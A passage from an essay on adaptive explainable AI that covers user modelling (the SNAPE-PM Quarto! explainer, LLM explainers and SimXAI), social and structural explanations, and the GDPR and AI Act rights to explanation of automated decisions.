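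The required level of knowledge is also much easier to set for Quarto!, where the explainee needs to know enough to play. For the kidney program, the level depends on whether the user is deciding about the operation, checking the software or waiting for surgery, and somebody has to decide what each kind of user must know.

Research on tutoring, as well as these interviews, supports keeping some record of the user. Terfloth and colleagues cite Nückles and colleagues (2006), who found that tutors with accurate information about a learner's prior knowledge made targeted adjustments and communicated more effectively. They also cite Wittwer and colleagues (2010), who found that explanations adapted to a learner's current understanding had better results than uniform ones. Both findings support tracking knowledge, but they provide less support for tracking interests or for dividing knowledge or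 interests into Architecture and Relevance.

### Wanting and needing

The doctor wanted to know how to lower the risk, but needed to know that the program couldn't provide that information. A system that responded only to the stated interest might have listed the contributing factors again, with creatinine at the top, and reinforced the mistake. The study of nine explainers can't be used to separate interest from need, because it measured one by asking about the other.

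A third row for what the user's task requires would improve the table. For the doctor, it would include the facts that the program ignores medicines and that its estimate is no guide to treatment. Unlike the other rows, which describe the user, this one describes the task, and developers and clinicians can write much of it in advance. It would also provide the "required level" that the rules leave unspecified.

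Giving people information because they need it risks overruling their wishes. A patient who doesn't want to hear the odds before an operation may have good reasons, and so may a busy physician who skips the section on training data. The third row should therefore be short, limited to facts whose absence could lead the user to do something harmful or miss a chance to object. Whether to provide other facts should depend on the user's interest.

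### Privacy and persuasion

Recording interests can be more intrusive than recording knowledge. If the loan applicant asks how a missed payment would affect the score, the bank could read the question as a sign that the applicant expects to miss one. A patient who asks whether heavy drinking raises the risk of kidney injury may be revealing something they haven't told the surgeon. If users think such questions will count against them, they will stop asking, and the partner model will get worse.

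The danger grows with the length of the record. In *Uncommon ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues propose an agent that remembers its earlier interactions with a user and uses that memory to estimate what information will be most pertinent. This could spare the doctor the same introduction every morning. It would also leave the hospital with a history of what the doctor had failed to understand, which a manager might want to use in the doctor's next appraisal.

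Some of this is avoidable. The bank could keep the explaining system's record away from the people and programs that decide on loans, and delete it when the conversation ends unless the applicant asks to keep it. The system could also record less. None of the five rules uses the user's mood or insecurity, so a system that follows them doesn't need to store either. If the bank deletes the record, a returning user has to start again, but for a refused loan that means perhaps one extra question.

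Persuasion is harder to prevent, since it can use the same information that a good explanation needs. A record of what the applicant doesn't know is also a list of what the system could leave out without the applicant noticing. Suppose the applicant doesn't know that a loan officer can review the figures, and reviews cost the bank money. The system could save the bank that money by answering every question truthfully, focusing on paying off debt because the applicant is interested in that, and never mentioning the review.

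The third row gives some protection here too. If the right to a review is among the facts that every refused applicant must hear, the partner model can affect only when and how the system mentions it. Someone outside the bank could check this by posing as applicants with different apparent interests and comparing what the system tells each one.

Another possible safeguard is to let users see the record and correct it. In educational software, such a record is called an "open learner model". The kidney program could show the doctor lines such as "You want to lower this patient's risk" and "You know which inputs the program uses", each with a button to change it. This suits the four entries well because they are short and in plain language. Letting users see the record would also discourage designers from storing a judgement like "insecure", which few would want the user to read.

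But users don't have the same authority over every entry. If the doctor says, "I don't want to lower the risk, I want to know whether to postpone", the system should accept this. If the doctor ticks a box saying they understand what the program is for, they may be mistaken, as in this example. People tend to overestimate how well they understand devices, so the system should check such a correction by asking, for instance, whether a lower creatinine reading would protect the patient's kidneys.

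A user also can't learn what the system does with the record just by seeing it. The loan applicant could find all four entries accurate and still not learn about the review. A doctor between two patients is unlikely to inspect anything, so the default settings will matter more than the controls.

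## How the system chooses what to say next

The five rules from the interviews with student explainers don't settle what to do when two rules apply at once, and they depend on the system already having an accurate record of the user. In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) approach both problems with probabilities. Their program, developed at Bielefeld, explains Quarto! in a text window. After each statement, the user can click a happy or unhappy smiley, type a question, or do nothing. The program then updates its estimates about the user and calculates what to say next.

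### What the program keeps track of

The program stores the game as a knowledge graph, a network of small facts such as "strategy is complex". Each fact has a complexity from 1 to 3 and a list of preconditions, which are other facts that help the user understand it. The program also keeps a level of understanding for each fact, which is its estimate of how well the user has grasped that fact. Positive feedback raises the level and negative feedback lowers it.

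Four more estimates describe the user:

| Estimate | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Earlier experience with board games | Positive feedback |
| Cognitive load | How much working memory the explanation takes up | Slower typing and more deletions than usual for this user |
| Attentiveness | Whether the user is taking in the statements | How often the user gives feedback |
| Cooperativeness | Willingness to take an active part | Typed questions |

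Each estimate can be low, medium or high, and the program holds a probability for each value. A dynamic Bayesian network links the estimates to the evidence, to each other and to their own earlier values. For expertise, the standard rule for such networks gives this update:

P(Eₜ | all feedback) ∝ P(posₜ | Eₜ) × Σ P(Eₜ | Eₜ₋₁) × P(Eₜ₋₁ | earlier feedback)

Here Eₜ is the user's expertise at turn t, and posₜ records whether the user gave positive feedback in that turn. The sum over the possible earlier values carries the old estimate forward. The first factor is the probability of the new feedback at each level of expertise, and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. If experts click the happy smiley more often than beginners, each click moves some probability towards high expertise.

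The link between expertise and positive feedback comes from a study of an earlier version of the program, SNAPE. People who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback, but negative feedback was unrelated to self-rated expertise. As a result, an expert who follows everything without clicking will look like a beginner to the system.

### Choosing a move

The program chooses its next statement by setting up a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It lists the possible states, the moves available in each, the probability that a move leads to a given new state, and a reward for each move. These probabilities and rewards usually stay fixed, but in SNAPE-PM they depend on the estimates about the user, so the program builds a new process after every update.

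It has three kinds of action, which it can carry out through nine moves:

- **Provide** a new fact, as a plain statement or a comparison with another game. The reward is the average level of understanding of the fact's preconditions, minus 1.
- **Deepen** a fact that the user has heard but not understood, with a paraphrase, extra information, an example or a comparison. The reward is −1, minus the fact's distance in the graph from the last one mentioned.
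- **Answer** a question with a statement, a yes or no, or a restatement of what the user said. The reward is 0.

Moves that don't fit the situation, such as answering when nobody has asked anything, get a large negative reward. Since no reward is above zero, the program in effect looks for the way to get every fact understood with the smallest total penalty.

Suppose the user clicks the unhappy smiley after hearing that the opponent picks their piece, and the level of understanding for this fact falls to 0.4. This fact is the only precondition of the next one. Providing the next fact immediately has a reward of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, while paraphrasing the old one has a reward of −1. A program that looked only one move ahead would therefore provide the next fact.

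But the user has to understand the old fact eventually. If a paraphrase raises its level to 0.8, which is enough to count as understood, the new fact costs 0.2, for a total of 1.2. If the program introduces the new fact first, returning to the old one costs 2 because it is now one step away in the graph, for a total of 2.6. The program should therefore paraphrase now.

SNAPE-PM makes such comparisons using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. It handles one block of related facts at a time to keep the search fast enough for a conversation.

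The estimates about the user mainly affect how the program presents a fact. With expertise E on a scale from 0 to 1 and complexity c, it predicts these levels of understanding for a new fact:

plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E/c)

comparison: 0.5 × (1 + E²/c)

The two are equal when E is 0.5. For a simple fact (c = 1) and a user with expertise of 0.8, the program estimates 0.70 for a plain statement and 0.82 for a comparison, for example with chess. For a user with expertise of 0.2, the plain statement scores slightly higher. Attentiveness works in a similar way. If it is 0.6, the program gives a paraphrase an 80 percent chance of being understood and an example 60 percent. When the user's cognitive load is high, the program limits how many facts it puts into one statement.

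Earlier research supports the direction of some of these effects, but the researchers chose the formulas and constants themselves. A different constant in the first formula would change the point at which the program starts comparing Quarto! with chess.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

Robrecht and colleagues first tried the program on five types of simulated listener, named after characters from *Harry Potter*, with 140 explanations for each. Four of them behaved consistently:

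| Listener | Turns without feedback | Positive share of feedback | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 30% | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 482 |

The program mostly gave Hermione and Ron new facts, and spent more turns going deeper into earlier ones with Harry and Neville. The fifth listener, Luna, switched behaviour every 30 turns. The estimate of her expertise dropped quickly when frequent feedback turned negative, but recovered very slowly when positive feedback was only occasional.

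These results show that the program responds to feedback, but not that its responses help anyone, because a simulated listener is only a set of probabilities and doesn't learn. Real users may also give the program less feedback than simulated listeners do. In a study of a related program, people typed questions or comments in at most about 10 percent of turns, compared with up to 60 percent when the explainer was human.

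The same three researchers then ran a preregistered online study with 199 people, described in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling*. They divided participants evenly between three versions:

- **Baseline:** The program stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. This took 80 turns.
- **Knowledge-adaptive:** Feedback changed the levels of understanding, but the four estimates about the user stayed fixed. The average was 147 turns.
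- **Fully adaptive:** Feedback changed everything. The average was 146 turns.

Participants then answered a 32-item questionnaire, which included game situations in which they had to choose what to do. The fully adaptive group had better general understanding (p = .028) and deep understanding (p = .036) than the baseline group. The test statistics imply an advantage of a little under half a standard deviation. The knowledge-adaptive group scored in between and didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

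Robrecht and colleagues conclude that the broader partner model improves understanding, but the study doesn't establish this. The relevant comparison is between the two adaptive versions, which differed by only about 0.14 standard deviations by the same rough calculation. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 800 people in each group. The knowledge-adaptive version was also at a disadvantage because it fixed everybody's expertise at 0.75. At that level the formulas favour comparisons with other games, which are least useful to beginners.

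The advantage over the baseline is better supported, but it could have several causes. Baseline users got little more than half as many turns, heard no fact twice and couldn't ask questions. A better test of adaptation would give each control user an explanation adapted to another user. The control group would then hear just as much repetition, but at the points where the other user had needed it.

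Users of both adaptive versions felt more in control than baseline users, but found the explanation less consistent. They also rated the fully adaptive version as less relevant and less structured than the baseline. One reason may be that the program sometimes recognised a question correctly but explained something else first, because the user had not yet understood the facts behind the answer. The program may have calculated that this was the best move, but the user saw only that it had not answered the question. A sentence such as "I'll come to that, but first you need one more rule" might have prevented the confusion, and the researchers plan to add such remarks.

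### When adapting doesn't help

Other studies of adaptive explanation have had mixed results. In a 2023 study of SNAPE, only the version that kept adapting during the explanation significantly improved deep understanding. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) cites that study as evidence that interaction can also take longer and reduce satisfaction. It adds that in a 2019 study by Axelsson and Skantze, adaptive explanations did not consistently do better than fixed ones.

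In their own experiment, Mindlin and colleagues used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the explanations in a report, while the other got the same explanations by clicking ready-made questions in a chat window. Afterwards, the chat group predicted the model's output better (p = .004), although the analysis left out nearly half of the 200 people recruited.

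The chat program had no model of its user, so users adapted the explanations themselves by choosing which questions to ask. The users who learned the most tended to ask what would happen if a single attribute changed. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated this kind of explanation the least useful. A system that learned from such ratings might stop giving the explanations that help most.

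Leaving the choice to users has drawbacks too. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, included a version in which users had to open the details themselves. This improved understanding compared with no explanation, but the extra tapping got in the way, and unlike explanations that were always visible, it didn't increase satisfaction. Someone glancing at a recommendation has less reason to explore than someone about to take a test on a model.

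The evidence for adapting explanations to different types of user seems weaker. Researchers have proposed tailoring them to age, gender, experience or personality, but *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) casts doubt on this. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of task plans to profiles such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". Participants' understanding tended to rise, but they matched explanations to the intended profile only 50 percent of the time in one case study and 62 percent in the other.

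Adapting to people's questions looks more promising than guessing what they need from their age or job title, because a question shows fairly directly what a person is missing. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries, some of them fixed versions written by experts and others that a language model had personalised using the reader's questions. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the fixed summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones (p = .009).

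### Adding an interest in Architecture or Relevance

SNAPE-PM has no variable for what the user wants to know, and its graph doesn't label facts as Architecture or Relevance. The program comes from a different project at the same research centre and does not appear in *TRR 318; TP A04*, Paderborn University's publication list for the project that studies the two sides.

An invented example shows how an interest variable could work. Suppose a user is mainly interested in either Architecture or Relevance, and the program starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. In any turn, a user interested in Relevance asks about strategy with a probability of 0.6, and a user interested in Architecture does so with a probability of 0.2. When the user asks such a question, the belief changes as follows:

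P(Relevance | question) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second question about strategy would raise the belief to 0.9. But if the user had asked nothing in the first turn, it would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.33, so the program would treat silence as a sign of interest in Architecture, which would be a mistake with somebody who rarely asks about anything. Linking interest to cooperativeness would largely solve this. If uncooperative users ask about strategy a tenth as often, whichever topic interests them (0.06 and 0.02), a question still raises the belief to 0.75, but silence lowers it only to 0.49.

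The belief also has to affect what the program says. A designer could give each fact a bonus of, say, 0.4 times the probability that the user is interested in its side. After one question about strategy, Relevance facts would gain 0.3 and Architecture facts 0.1, so the program would choose Relevance when the user understood the preconditions of both facts equally well. If the strategic point depended on a rule that the user hadn't grasped, its basic reward would be lower, which could outweigh the bonus. The program would then explain the rule first because the strategic point depended on it, which is a better reason for starting with Architecture than the human explainers' habit.

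Labelling the facts would be technically simple because the graph already stores several properties of each one, though the goal of the game would be as hard to classify as it was for human coders. Other changes would be more fundamental. SNAPE-PM finishes one block of facts before starting the next unless the user asks about something else, so the bonus could do little more than reorder facts within a block. The program must also eventually convey every mandatory fact. This suits Quarto!, but for an AI system the list of mandatory facts would have to depend on the user's task.

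A single variable with two states also can't represent someone who is interested in both sides or in neither, so a real system would need one variable for each side. Its designers would have to estimate the probabilities from data, for instance by asking people what they want to know and counting their questions. It would often be simpler for the program to ask the user. SNAPE-PM can't do this yet, and it doesn't use remarks such as "I often play board games" as evidence of expertise.

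### Language models as explainers

A language model can respond to such a remark even if no one has defined a variable for it. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Leandra Fichtel, Maximilian Spliethöver and colleagues tested how well a model explains with only a prompt to guide it. Participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about Quarto!, black holes or the sleep cycle from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The base prompt instructed the model to act as an explainer. The enhanced prompt added instructions to monitor the user's understanding and scaffold its explanations, and defined both terms. The analysis covers 277 of the 300 people who finished.

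The enhanced prompt did change the conversations. The model tested prior knowledge and asked check questions more often, and participants sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2) and did more of the explaining themselves. But they didn't end up understanding more:

| | Base prompt | Enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for co-construction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 75.1% | 74.6% |
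| Enabledness questions correct | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the difference in ratings was significant. The enabledness scores for Quarto! alone, 59.6 and 66.1 percent, did not differ significantly either.

More participants scored very well on comprehension with the enhanced prompt, and more scored badly. The researchers take this as a sign that co-construction helped some participants, but it may equally have confused others. Participants who explained more themselves also understood slightly more. The correlation was weak (0.16), and it may arise because people who understand a topic have more to say about it.

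To study scaffolding, the researchers looked at 14 conversations in which a participant signalled confusion. By a standard measure of readability, the model's next explanations became on average about 15 percent simpler for the sleep cycle and 14 percent simpler for black holes, but 38 percent more complex for Quarto!. These averages are very uncertain because there were so few conversations, and a good example can help even if its sentences are longer. Participants typed everything, so the model couldn't see their facial expressions. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and today's much stronger models may scaffold more reliably.

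More recent systems often give the language model a narrower job. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the conversational part of an older program, TalkToModel, with a small language model that can call 11 functions. The functions return a prediction, explain it, find changes that would alter it, or describe the data and the model. The language model picks a function, asks for any missing details and puts the result into words.

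Thirty laypeople used both versions to answer questions about a model trained on diabetes data. With the new version, they got 92.1 percent right, compared with 59.0 percent with the old one, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Since the underlying explanations were the same, the improvement came from how the new version handled the conversation. The old version often failed to carry context forward, for example by misinterpreting what "it" referred to.

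The language model still made mistakes. In tests on long conversations, it chose the right function 92.5 to 96 percent of the time, and its wording matched the function's output in 91.5 to 93.6 percent of cases. If these errors are independent, about one answer in eight contains at least one. An answer that matches the output can still be wrong if the function returns something misleading.

Most of the 11 functions concern Architecture. One covers the model's strengths and limitations, but none covers how a loan applicant can ask for a review. Developers can add functions, so a bank could supply one that returns the applicant's options. If the language model recognised the applicant's question, it could then answer without making anything up.

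Other systems divide the work between several language models. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) does this for planning software, partly because there is too little specialised data to train one model for the whole task. Serafim and colleagues (2025) use several models to give non-experts simplified explanations of any classifier's decisions. A designer could use one of the models only to track what the user knows and wants to know. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that several comparable systems are demonstrations without any evaluation. They also criticise one, ECHO, for relying on users to make the model retry until they are satisfied, since a plausible but wrong answer may satisfy them.

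Overreliance is another reason for caution. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), the study of chat interfaces described earlier, reports limited gains in understanding and suggests that a language model's fluent answers can make explanations seem more plausible. The SimXAI study measured whether people could find out what a model does, but not whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

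### An explicit or an implicit model of the user

SNAPE-PM has an explicit user model, a set of named variables whose values a developer can read. A language model working only from the conversation has at most an implicit one in its internal activity.

The explicit kind makes it easier to guarantee what a user hears. The program's graph records which facts are mandatory and which the user has understood, so a developer can make sure the program covers every mandatory fact. A developer can also prompt a language model to mention that the kidney program ignores medicines, but then needs a separate check that it did.

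Explicit models are also easier to examine. If SNAPE-PM makes a confusing comparison with chess, a developer can look up the expertise estimate behind it. Researchers can hold one estimate fixed and repeat the study, which is hard to do with a human explainer. A language model asked why it chose an example will produce a reason, but this may be another unfaithful self-explanation. But a clearly named variable can still be inaccurate. SNAPE-PM estimates "cognitive load" largely from typing, so a user who stops to answer the phone and then corrects a few typos could look overloaded.

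Language models are far more flexible than SNAPE-PM because they can handle unexpected wording and changes of topic. Someone has to build a new graph for every subject SNAPE-PM explains. This would be manageable for a loan formula with three inputs and a page of bank policy, but hardly for a general-purpose assistant.

Combining these approaches seems most practical for decisions such as loans. SNAPE-PM already uses a language model to interpret typed questions. The same model could turn "I often play board games" into evidence about expertise, which the network would use to update its estimate. Functions like those in SimXAI could supply the facts, and ordinary code could add any that the user must be told. The language model would sometimes misread the user, but the user could see the mistaken entry and correct it.

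Robrecht and colleagues plan to compare their program with an explainer based entirely on a language model. To find out what the explicit user model contributes, they would also need to have the same language model explain the same facts at the same length, with and without access to the record.

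## Organisations, law and who decides what is relevant

SNAPE-PM selects its next statement from the facts in its graph, and somebody has to decide which facts go in. With Quarto! this hardly matters, because nobody gains by leaving out a rule. But a bank that explains its own loan refusals could gain by leaving out facts, because it chose the scoring program, set the pass mark and makes money from the loans it approves.

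*Please Explain* (Hafermalz and Huysman, 2021) argues that work on XAI has mostly overlooked organisations. It compares documents from DARPA, the US military's research agency, with ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. DARPA funded a large XAI programme that aimed to make models easier to understand without losing much accuracy. The expert group also asked organisations to explain why they deployed a system and how far it shapes their decisions. A system designed around one explainer and one explainee could leave out both of these explanations even if its record of the user were perfect.

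Such omissions matter most for Relevance, because people can disagree about what a system is for. Between 2015 and 2021, a company developed an algorithm for Austria's public employment service that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors were to use the scores when deciding what support to offer. The official aims were more efficient consultations, more effective support and less arbitrary decisions. Critics warned that the algorithm would discriminate against marginalised groups, who would have no way to contest it. Privacy objections stopped the project before any counsellor used the algorithm. If a job-seeker had asked what the score was for, a truthful answer could have listed the three official aims without mentioning the risk of missing out on a training course.

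### Adding colleagues to the explanation

In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) propose Social Transparency, which shows users how other people have dealt with the system's advice. Next to each recommendation, the user sees who did what with earlier ones, when, and why. The idea came out of workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. It requires no change to the model, and *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) adds that it doesn't matter whether the model is opaque.

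The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used or built AI systems, eight of them sellers. Each played a salesperson quoting a client a price for software. An imaginary AI recommended $100 and listed the features it had based this price on. Participants named a price, read how three colleagues had handled the AI's recommendations, and named a price again. Twenty-six lowered their price, and the average fell by a third, from $110.70 to $73.80.

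The colleagues' comments clearly influenced participants, but the study can't show that the new prices were better, because the sale was invented. Participants' prices also moved much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. This could be because they had learned something useful or were copying their colleagues. Ehsan et al. mention the second possibility, and did not design the study to measure the size of the effect.

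Stronger evidence comes from *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023), which describes a real company that spent $5 million on a pricing system. The system, which the paper calls Kuro, was 90 percent accurate and displayed its top three features and its confidence, yet only 10 percent of the sellers used it. Sellers who overrode a price faced audits, and junior sellers did not know which changes were acceptable. The researchers asked sellers to record in a shared spreadsheet how they had handled borderline recommendations and why. Sellers made over 400 entries in the first week, and usage rose to 42 percent. After the company built the same information into Kuro, usage reached 87 percent.

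The study covered one firm with no comparison group, and one of the researchers worked on the project for a year, so that attention may also have increased use. Higher use doesn't mean better prices, especially as junior sellers already tended to trust Kuro too much. Still, the increase was large, and the technical explanations alone had plainly not persuaded people to use the system.

The paper's title refers to computer scientist Mark Ackerman's term for the divide between what people need socially and what software can support. The researchers map this divide under technical headings (data, model and explanations) and social ones (trust, values and whether users can act on explanations). Engineers, managers, data scientists, vice-presidents and design researchers chose these headings in workshops. The workshops did not include sellers, whom the researchers consulted separately, or the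 clients who paid the prices. A method for bringing in the organisation can therefore still leave out people affected by its decisions.

The paper's mental health case has a similar conflict. Clinicians tried a prototype that analysed Facebook posts patients had agreed to share. They wanted to see how colleagues had acted on its results, but they also worried that patients would censor themselves once they knew clinicians were reading.

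### Causes outside the model

Colleagues' comments explain how people use a system, but not why it has the data it has. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes "socio-structural" explanations for this, which describe how institutions, norms and the distribution of resources contribute to a model's output.

They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides beforehand to give exactly one A in a class of fifty, and Mary gets it. Her writing an original and thoughtful paper doesn't fully explain the A, since other students may have done so too. She got it because hers was the best paper and the grading rule allowed only one.

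Their invented hiring model shows the same problem in software. It deducts 0.1 points for each year of a career gap. Suppose 40 percent of female candidates have gaps averaging 2.5 years, and 10 percent of male candidates have gaps averaging one year. The average deduction is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 points across all women and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 across all men. A feature attribution would correctly show that a woman with a 2.5-year gap lost 0.25 points for it, but not that the rule deducts ten times as much from women as from men on average, or that this has to do with who looks after children.

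A widely used US algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, which its developers treated as a measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker to get the same score as white patients. An explanation of the model would probably list past costs as an important input, but it wouldn't show that low costs can mean poor access to care rather than good health.

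Part of this fits the two-sided scheme easily. The model's prediction of costs belongs under Architecture, and hospitals' use of the model to find patients in need belongs under Relevance. A bridging statement could then warn that the model underrates patients who have had trouble getting care. But someone has to know about unequal access to write this statement, and nothing in the scheme would prompt them to look for it.

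Smart and Kasirzadeh present an argument but don't test whether such explanations help anyone. The explanations seem most useful to developers, who can choose a better measure of need. A patient whom the program turned down needs to know how to get the decision changed, and a history of unequal healthcare may help only as grounds for a complaint. Social causes are also harder to check than a sum of SHAP values, and experts may disagree about them.

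### Is the explanation in the model at all?

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) make a more radical criticism in *Emergent, not Immanent*, based on the work of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. Barad builds on Niels Bohr's view that what a physicist observes depends on the measuring apparatus. In Barad's theory, the observer, the instrument and the object don't exist as separate things before the measurement. Applied to XAI, this means that an explanation emerges from the model, the tool, the person interpreting the results and the setting, rather than already existing inside the model for someone to extract.

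Morreale and colleagues give an example from research on the inner workings of language models, in which researchers grouped several of a model's features under the label "Michael Jordan", although some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. The label partly reflected what people found recognisable. Every such choice highlights some things and hides others, so Morreale and colleagues hold the people who make it responsible for what it leaves out.

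They suggest that interfaces should show several explanations side by side and leave disagreements visible. They imagine a tool for a music generator that lets a developer explore what the model has learned about "sacred" music by varying the prompt and the training catalogue. The developer might find that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue includes songs from a particular region. The tool doesn't exist yet, and the paper includes no study of users.

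The modest version of this view is surely right, since changing the comparison group changed the SHAP values for the refused loan even though the formula stayed the same. The strong version, that there is nothing to find until somebody interprets the model, is much less convincing, because the loan formula gives the same figures the same score regardless of who asks or which tool they use.

The theory also doesn't establish who must answer for the consequences, which an applicant with a complaint needs to know. Morreale and colleagues insist on asking this question, but they reject the idea that responsibility divides cleanly among the parts of such an arrangement.

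### What people ask when they have to decide

If Relevance is contested, one way to find out what belongs in an explanation is to let people without technical training judge a system. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Austrian employment algorithm. Forty-three people took part, 12 alone and 31 in eight groups. They could read up to 36 short explanations, each answering one question, with nine each on the data, the system's details, its usage and its context. The first two categories are mostly Architecture and the other two mostly Relevance.

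Participants worked through four tasks about a fictional job-seeker, such as working out whether he could appeal, and then decided whether the employment service should introduce the system. Context was the only category of explanation they requested in every session, and the one they requested most overall. They were interested in the system's political background and in job-seekers' inability to contest its decisions. But they also considered the system's details central, especially the weight it gave to each characteristic.

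One participant's change of mind shows how Architecture and Relevance can depend on each other. This person had supported the system because it might relieve counsellors of some work, but reconsidered after learning from the weights that the model favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. For them, a fact about Architecture decided whether the system served an acceptable purpose, and an explanation confined to Relevance would have left that fact out.

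Seven of the eight groups voted against the system. The exception was a group of retired volunteers, who said the decision no longer affected them. One of them agreed to a yes for the sake of an overall solution, and another voted yes while leaning towards no. A group of job-seekers jointly voted no, but three of its five members voted yes in private afterwards. A group's decision can therefore differ from what its members think.

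People who worked alone solved about 3.2 of the four tasks on average, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. Schmude and colleagues suggest that working alone made it easier to concentrate. Education may also explain some of the difference, since 11 of the 12 people who worked alone had been to university, compared with only about half of the group members. But groups heard more points of view, which several people who worked alone said they had missed.

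The two groups of job-seekers, whom the system would have scored, had the most trouble with the material. One participant compared it to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Asking the people affected what they need to know is not enough if the explanations are too hard for them to use.

### What the law requires

European law settles some of what an organisation must explain. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to the significance and envisaged consequences for them. The logic falls mostly under Architecture, and the significance and consequences fall under Relevance. Article 15 also covers the purposes of using the person's data, but these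 are the organisation's own purposes, as it describes them.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what "logic" means here (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

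The standard requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a language model's fluent account that satisfies the customer but doesn't match that procedure would fail. The same account could still pass Esposito's test of whether the listener can respond and object. The Court also connected the explanation with the customer's need to contest the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that the details were a trade secret. The Court held that a company which makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the customer may know.

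The GDPR rule has a large gap because many organisations have a person make the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A doctor's decision that considers a kidney estimate among many other things would probably still fall outside the rule.

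Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions are not fully automated. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply if other EU law already provides this right. Medical software usually counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the kidney patient would generally have no claim under Article 86.

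| | Architecture | Relevance | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The logic involved | Significance and envisaged consequences for the person | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure | The main elements of the decision, where these include its reasons | The deployer, which uses the AI system |

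The date Article 86 takes effect is not entirely clear. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so on a literal reading it kept the earlier date. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk was also postponed, so a company could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until that provision applies. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For now, a refused loan applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

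The Act also covers the provider's purpose and other people's concerns separately. It defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. One of the postponed rules requires public bodies and organisations that score people's credit to assess, before first using a system, which groups it could harm. An explaining system could draw on both the provider's documents and this assessment, although organisations write the assessment of their own use themselves.

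### Can Relevance hold all of this?

The Paderborn researchers could reply that none of this requires a new theory. Relevance already includes consequences and values, and ARIadne, the related model for teaching, also includes laws and social effects. A bank's motives or the history of unequal healthcare would be further items under relevance.

A category this wide no longer helps a designer much, because it would cover tactics in a board game, the purpose of a loan score, the effect of a refusal and who profits. A system that records a user's strong interest in Relevance would still have almost no basis for choosing what to explain. The category would also be harder to apply consistently. Even for Quarto!, coders who had only the written definitions reached just moderate agreement.

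A better solution may be to widen the system being explained. The artifact that refuses a loan is arguably the bank's whole procedure, including the program, the pass mark, the staff and the rules for overruling a score. All of these are then Architecture in the ordinary sense, because they are parts of something people built for a purpose. Kuro's audits would also count, and they explained more about the sellers' behaviour than the model's top three features did. Article 86 fits this wider view, since it concerns the AI system's role in a procedure.

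Each relevance entry would then need a label identifying whose concern it is. The bank wants to limit its losses, the applicant wants to know whether to reapply, and a regulator may want to know whether some groups fare worse. If an applicant asked what the score is for, a system with these labels could answer that the bank uses it to avoid bad loans, and that for the applicant it means a refusal, which they can ask a loan officer to review. Nobody has tested whether the proposed labels would help.

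Describing the Architecture of artifacts would still leave out some of the critics' material, such as unequal access to healthcare, which nobody designed as part of a procedure. Information about it has to come from people who know the setting, including those the system affects. These people also need some say over the list of facts that every user must hear, because an organisation that writes the list alone has a reason to keep it short.

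### Who must answer

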